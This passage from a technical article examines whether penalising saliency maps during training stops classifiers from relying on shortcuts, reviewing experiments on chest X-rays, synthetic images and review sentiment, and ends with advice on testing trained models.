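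Both derivatives contain $1/T$, so they grow without limit as $T$ approaches zero. If the totals are 0.002 and 0.008 instead, the shares are the same but the derivatives are 80 and −20. To get the derivative with respect to a weight $\theta$, we multiply each term by $\operatorname{sign}(g_k)\,\partial g_k/\partial\theta$ and sum the results. If the map is faint only because the last layer has small weights, this second factor is also small for weights in earlier layers and offsets the large $1/T$. But if the map is faint because large positive and negative contributions cancel within the network, the second factor can stay large. A tiny change to a weight can then rearrange the entire normalised map, and one such image can dominate a training step.

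Some programs limit these jumps by adding a constant $c$ to the divisor. The share becomes $S = M/(T+c)$, where $M$ is the masked total, and its derivative cannot exceed $1/c$ in size. But the constant brings back the reward for shrinking both the masked and unmasked totals. With $c = 1$, masked and unmasked totals of 2 and 8 give a share of 0.18, totals of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.10, and totals of 0.02 and 0.08 give 0.018. A smaller constant reduces this reward but allows larger jumps in training.

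Another option is to control the total directly. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does this for maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes relevance scores backward through the network. It measures the usual total of the absolute scores in an ordinary network and uses it to set limits that prevent what it calls "unnatural solutions". For stability, its loss changes from quadratic to linear at high values. The method needs a reference network and two additional constants for each layer that the loss covers. The same idea would work for input gradients, though an ordinary network's total is only a rough guide if much of it came from the shortcut.

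### Lower gradients through confidence

When a saliency map is the gradient of a probability, a network can shrink it by making its logits larger. The two-class probability gradient is $p(1-p)\nabla z$, where $z$ is the difference between the two logits. At $z = 4$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0177. Doubling all the logits doubles $\nabla z$ but moves $z$ to 8, where the factor is 0.00034. The gradient falls about 26-fold and a squared penalty on it falls nearly 700-fold, but every predicted class stays the same.

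This route is easier than shrinking because it also lowers the cross-entropy. The table shows the size of the gradient for several outputs, relative to the original $\nabla z$, after halving or doubling all the logits of a correctly classified image.

| Quantity | Halved ($z = 2$) | Original ($z = 4$) | Doubled ($z = 8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit difference | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient of the probability | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.0007 |
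| Gradient of the loss | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.0007 |
| Gradient of the summed log-probabilities | 0.38 | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

The logit difference and Ross and colleagues' summed log-probabilities both remove the reward for confidence. They reward smaller logits instead, though the cross-entropy discourages those. Weight decay discourages large logits, so it limits how far a model can meet the target through confidence. A normalised map of a single image is the same in all three columns, apart from rounding errors when the gradient is tiny.

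Higher confidence can reduce a model's saliency for a shortcut on the training data while making the model more dependent on that shortcut elsewhere. Suppose both weights are doubled in the earlier model $z = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_2$ is the shortcut. At the training input $(1,\ 1)$, the probability's gradient for $x_2$ falls from 0.035 to 0.0013. At $(1,\ -1)$, where the features disagree, it rises from 0.5 to 1. If the training data contain only inputs where the features agree, a penalty on the probability's gradient shrinks even though the model has become more sensitive to $x_2$ where they disagree.

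Doubling the logits doesn't always help meet the target. At a logit difference of $z = 1$, it slightly raises the probability's gradient. Further scaling is certain to lower the gradient only when the logit difference is already above about 1.5, but training usually takes most images well past that point.

A penalty on a single logit can also fail because the shared shift described earlier can remove the shortcut from that logit's map without changing any probability. More generally, Srinivas and Fleuret discuss experiments in which fine-tuning changed a network's maps with little loss of accuracy.

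### Checking with a different map

Researchers often check a trained network with an explanation method that the training loss didn't include. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023), a paper on correcting models through user feedback, argues that using one explanation method doesn't guarantee that the whole model has changed, and recommends training with several together.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this on a language model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it to give high scores to the words that justified the label. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen justifying word outranks a randomly chosen other word (50% for a random ranking). One version of the loss used the attention weights in the model's top layer, which show how strongly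 that layer draws on each word, and another used gradient times input.

Training on attention raised attention's AUC from 35.6% to 78.6%, but the AUC of DecompX, a method that traces information through all the layers, only went from 57.5% to 57.8%. A separate analysis of each layer showed a change only in the top one. The network had evidently met the target in that layer and continued to use other words in the layers below.

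A target on gradient times input was harder to meet in this way, because this map covers the whole path from the words to the output. With the usual combined loss, its AUC rose only from 50.7% to 53.8%. When Ferreira and colleagues required the explanation loss to be close to the lowest value they could reach, the AUC rose to 81.5%, and this time DecompX also improved, to 64.8%. The stricter target on this gradient-based map therefore changed more of the model, but the classification score (F1) on sentences from the same source fell from 94.4% to 91.6%.

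Maps of a deep layer, such as GradCAM's, have a weakness similar to that of top-layer attention. They depend on the assumption that a location in the layer corresponds to the same location in the image. According to *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), networks trained with such a map in the loss easily learn to break this correspondence, a problem known as "spurious mapping". Background information can then reach the output through positions that the map displays over the object. An input gradient doesn't depend on this assumption because backpropagation continues to the pixels. It can therefore reveal the mismatch if the function isn't flat at that image.

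## Does a better saliency map mean a model that generalises better?

People usually train on saliency maps because they want a model that keeps working when a shortcut disappears. They assume that a network whose map highlights the right features will predict better on new data. Medical researchers often apply this assumption in reverse. When a chest X-ray classifier does badly at a new hospital and its map highlights the patient's shoulders, they blame the failure on the model's use of that region. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began with this assumption but came to doubt it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

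### Crosses and chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on three tasks. In each task, a shortcut predicts the label in the training images, but the relationship reverses in the validation and test images. They compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks marking the relevant part of each image.

They tried two penalties on the input gradient outside the relevant region. One was the 2017 loss of Ross and colleagues. The other, GradMask, uses the difference between the two logits:

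$$\lambda\,\Big\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_x\,|S_1 - S_0|\Big\|_2,$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 elsewhere. The remaining methods use a second copy of each image, with the pixels outside the region in random order. ActDiff penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the original and the shuffled copy. Adversarial invariance trains a second network to tell the two apart from those features, and trains the classifier to make this impossible. As a control, the researchers also trained a classifier on the shuffled copies alone, with no penalty, and tested it on normal images.

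They measured accuracy by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. To score a map, they selected as many of its top pixels as the mask contains, then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in at least one of them. If 50 of the top 100 pixels fall inside a 100-pixel mask, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. They trained every method ten times from different random starts.

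The synthetic task was to tell images with one small cross from images with two. In the 500 training images, a box sat in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. The ordinary network learned only the box, and its AUC fell to about 0. All five alternatives avoided this, although training with the gradient penalties was unstable and never reached the best accuracy. Across the runs, networks with better maps had a higher AUC.

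The X-ray tasks used real images and a weaker shortcut. In the site task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two collections of X-rays. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the view task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from the same side, front or back. The masks were boxes that experts drew around the affected areas. The table shows averages on the reversed test sets, with overlaps for plain gradient maps.

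| Training | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial invariance | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the site task, the control had the highest AUC, though its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. On the view task, GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing, while ActDiff had the highest AUC but worse maps than the ordinary network. Across all runs, overlap and AUC were unrelated on both tasks.

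The researchers also trained on versions of the data in which site and view did not predict the disease, so there was no shortcut to remove. On the site task, GradMask still improved the saliency map, raising the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC only rose from 0.93 to 0.94.

### A map that highlights an unlearned shortcut

In the control for the crosses task, shuffling scattered the pixels of the shortcut box during training, so the network could not learn which corner went with which label. It counted the crosses correctly on normal test images, yet its maps still highlighted the box, probably because filters that detect the strokes of a cross also respond to the edges of a box. The maps would then correctly show that the output is sensitive to the box, but not that the network learned to predict the label from it.

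On the X-rays too, training on shuffled copies raised the AUC but made the maps highlight the shoulders and other outer areas even more than ordinary training did. Choosing between the two networks by their maps would therefore have meant picking the one with the lower AUC.

Some of the improvements on the view task probably had little to do with the masks. In a second search for good settings, which allowed much weaker penalties, ActDiff reached an AUC of 0.71 with a penalty weight of about $10^{-12}$. A penalty that small normally vanishes in the rounding of 32-bit arithmetic, so something else must have raised the AUC from 0.20, possibly the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than for the ordinary network. Viviano and colleagues instead suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect here because the masks are small.

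The researchers also used images with the reversed shortcut to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. When they repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same shortcut as the training set, ActDiff's AUC on the view task was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. On the site task, the control (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still did better than ordinary training (0.64).

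The poor results of the 2017 loss are also hard to interpret. The search picked a penalty weight of 0.0001 on both tasks, the lowest value allowed in the main experiment, so the penalty probably did very little. A weight of 1 did not help either, but Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000.

### Shortcuts that have no location

On the crosses task, the shortcut (the box) and the real evidence (the crosses) are separate objects. A network that stops responding to the box has to use the crosses, so its map and its accuracy improve together. But an X-ray's site or view affects the whole image, including the area inside the mask. Machines produce images with different contrast and sharpness, and the view changes the apparent size and position of the organs.

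A small example shows why a mask can't help with this. Suppose the relevant region has 1,000 pixels with average brightness $\bar m$, and a network computes the logit difference

$$z = 40\,(\bar m - 0.5).$$

If images from hospital A have an average brightness of 0.4 and those from hospital B 0.6, $z$ is −4 for A and 4 for B. The gradient is 0.04 at every pixel in the region and zero outside it. The map therefore overlaps perfectly with the mask, and any penalty on the gradient outside the mask is zero, even though the network has learned only to recognise the hospital.

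Contrast, texture and object size can work as shortcuts in the same way. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) found signs of this problem. Covering the regions that contributed most to a shortcut made performance less even across groups on tissue images from several hospitals, and on skin lesion images for one of two networks. The paper suggests that the shortcut and the real evidence are harder to separate in those images.

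Shortcuts that have no specific location in the image, such as brightness, are only a plausible explanation for the X-ray results, because Viviano and colleagues did not isolate brightness or any other property. They also caution that their datasets were small and that the shifts between training and test data were very large.

### Can a map reveal an unknown shortcut?

In the studies so far, the researchers knew what the shortcut was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations would alert someone who didn't know about it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

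They then checked whether each network used the shortcut. They added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the signal. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

The table shows the structural similarity between the plain gradient maps and other maps in the experiments with the tag. Identical images score 1. The researchers treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

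| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut network against normal network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. For the dogs, the normal network's maps were even closer to a map of the tag alone. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a shortcut.

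The last row is less clear. On the researchers' scale, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar for most untagged images, so the shortcut did change the maps. But a user usually has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with, and nothing in a map of an untagged image indicates a tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the test images contained it.

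Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median for the network with the shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Telling people about possible shortcuts did not change the SmoothGrad median. Only TCAV, which measures sensitivity to a concept that the user names in advance, lowered the median to 2, and only among people who had been told about possible shortcuts.

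*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations can detect unknown shortcuts. It measures how far explanations diverge between networks with and without a shortcut, so a good score doesn't mean that someone with only one network would notice the problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises the usual practice of inspecting maps one image at a time, which assumes that people can see the shortcut. It instead uses correlations between rankings of image regions.

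### Corrections with very little data

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five corrections in conditions closer to those of a small medical project. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and a shortcut that agreed with the label in up to 98% of them. Each of the rarest combinations of label and shortcut had only eight training images and two validation images.

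One of the methods, RR-ClArC, is a gradient penalty without a spatial mask. It first finds the direction $v$ in which a hidden layer's features $a$ change when the shortcut is present. It then fine-tunes the network with the extra loss

$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a S \cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $S$ is a logit or a mixture of logits. Because $v$ is a direction in feature space, the penalty can target a colour cast that covers the whole image. It does require labels that state which images contain the shortcut.

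The table compares it with two other methods. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss and uses no explanations. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's prediction, asks a teacher whether the true label changed too, and trains on the images where it didn't. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
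|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 51.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| The same, with the shortcut in one class only | 75.4 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

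RR-ClArC improved results on eight of the nine datasets in the study, including one version of the colour cast, where it was the best method. This suggests that gradient penalties can work on shortcuts that have no specific location in the image if they act on the right quantity. CFKD had the highest accuracy on six of the nine, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information that the other methods lacked.

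With so few validation images, the choice of settings depended partly on luck. If one of the two images in a group changes from wrong to right, the average accuracy over the four groups rises by 12.5 points. This affected RR-ClArC most. On the follicles, it scored 68.8% when Delzer and Bender used automatically generated shortcut labels, which is worse than no correction.

Those labels came from SpRAy, a method that clusters the saliency maps of many images to find groups that the network classifies in different ways. It worked reliably only for the simple squares. For one version of the tissue images, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in a few of them, and missed the colour cast.

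### What separates the good results from the bad ones

Penalties on input gradients have done best when the shortcut was strong and easy to mask, as with the grey squares in Decoy MNIST. There, the rest of the image was enough to predict the label, and the squares no longer predicted it in the test images, so any improvement could show up in test accuracy. The X-ray tasks lacked at least one of these conditions, because the shortcut was not cleanly separated from the real evidence.

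Ordinary test images can hide an improvement in generalisation. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a network may lose accuracy on these images when it stops using a shortcut, because the shortcut still works there. Friedrich and colleagues used a penalty on GradCAM maps to train a network on skin lesions, which cut the share of the coloured patch that GradCAM highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%. The share highlighted by LIME, which the training did not use, fell from 63.6% to 34.7%. Accuracy stayed at 88.4%. If the patches in the test photos were still associated with benign lesions, the unchanged accuracy can't show whether the network became more reliable.

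A target can also exclude useful evidence. Ferreira and colleagues tested their film-review classifiers on reviews from four other sources. The strict target on gradient times input had changed the model beyond the map used in training, but it lowered the F1 score on all four sources, including a drop from 91.0% to 75.8% on one. The looser target on top-layer attention had hardly changed the model outside that layer, yet it raised the score on that same source from 91.0% to 93.1%, mainly because fewer training runs ended badly. Agreement with the human markings did not predict performance on other sources. Words that people leave unmarked may still help to classify a review, so forcing a model to ignore them doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut.

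Attention targets are not reliable either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested them on 14 text tasks with four language models, and each model improved on only six to eight of the tasks.

### How to test a trained model

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a shortcut is its accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, reported separately for each combination of label and shortcut. If the data reverse the relationship between shortcut and label, a result far below chance is especially informative, because it is hard to explain without a shortcut. The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 on the view task, for example, means it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones.

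This test can miss any shortcut that still holds in the new data. It can also raise a false alarm, because images from another hospital may be harder for unrelated reasons. Small groups make the result noisy. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points for a group of 100 images and 14 points for a group of eight.

A second approach is to change only the shortcut, for instance by adding a tag to an image or removing it. This compares the model's output at two values that occur in practice, so it can detect reliance on the shortcut even when the function is flat at both values and steep in between. Recording the change in the log-odds is better than counting changed predictions, because a tag that moves the log-odds from −6 to −1 raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.27 without changing the predicted class.

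Tests that edit the image can also mislead. Blanking out a region may change the prediction only because the network has never seen such an image, so it is often safer to replace the region with the same region from another real image. When an image contains two redundant shortcuts, removing one may not change the output. For example, if $t_1$ and $t_2$ are 1 when a tag and a stripe are present and 0 otherwise, and $z = 8\max(t_1, t_2) - 4$, removing either one from an image with both leaves $z$ at 4. Changes outside the mask also can't reveal a shortcut inside it. To test for a shortcut based on brightness or colour, the tester has to alter the whole image, for example by giving an image from one hospital the brightness typical of another.

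The third check is to apply a saliency method that was not used in training. This can show that a network met its saliency target without ceasing to rely on the unwanted features, as when LIME still highlights a region that has vanished from the gradient map. The method should work differently from the one used in training. SmoothGrad with little noise is a poor check on a gradient penalty because it averages the same gradients over a small neighbourhood of the input.

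Even when saliency maps improve under several methods, the model may not generalise better. On the site task, ActDiff raised the overlap with the mask from 0.40 to 0.62 for plain gradients, from 0.33 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.41 to 0.62 for a method that blanks out one patch at a time. The AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a smaller change than the typical difference between two runs of ordinary training.
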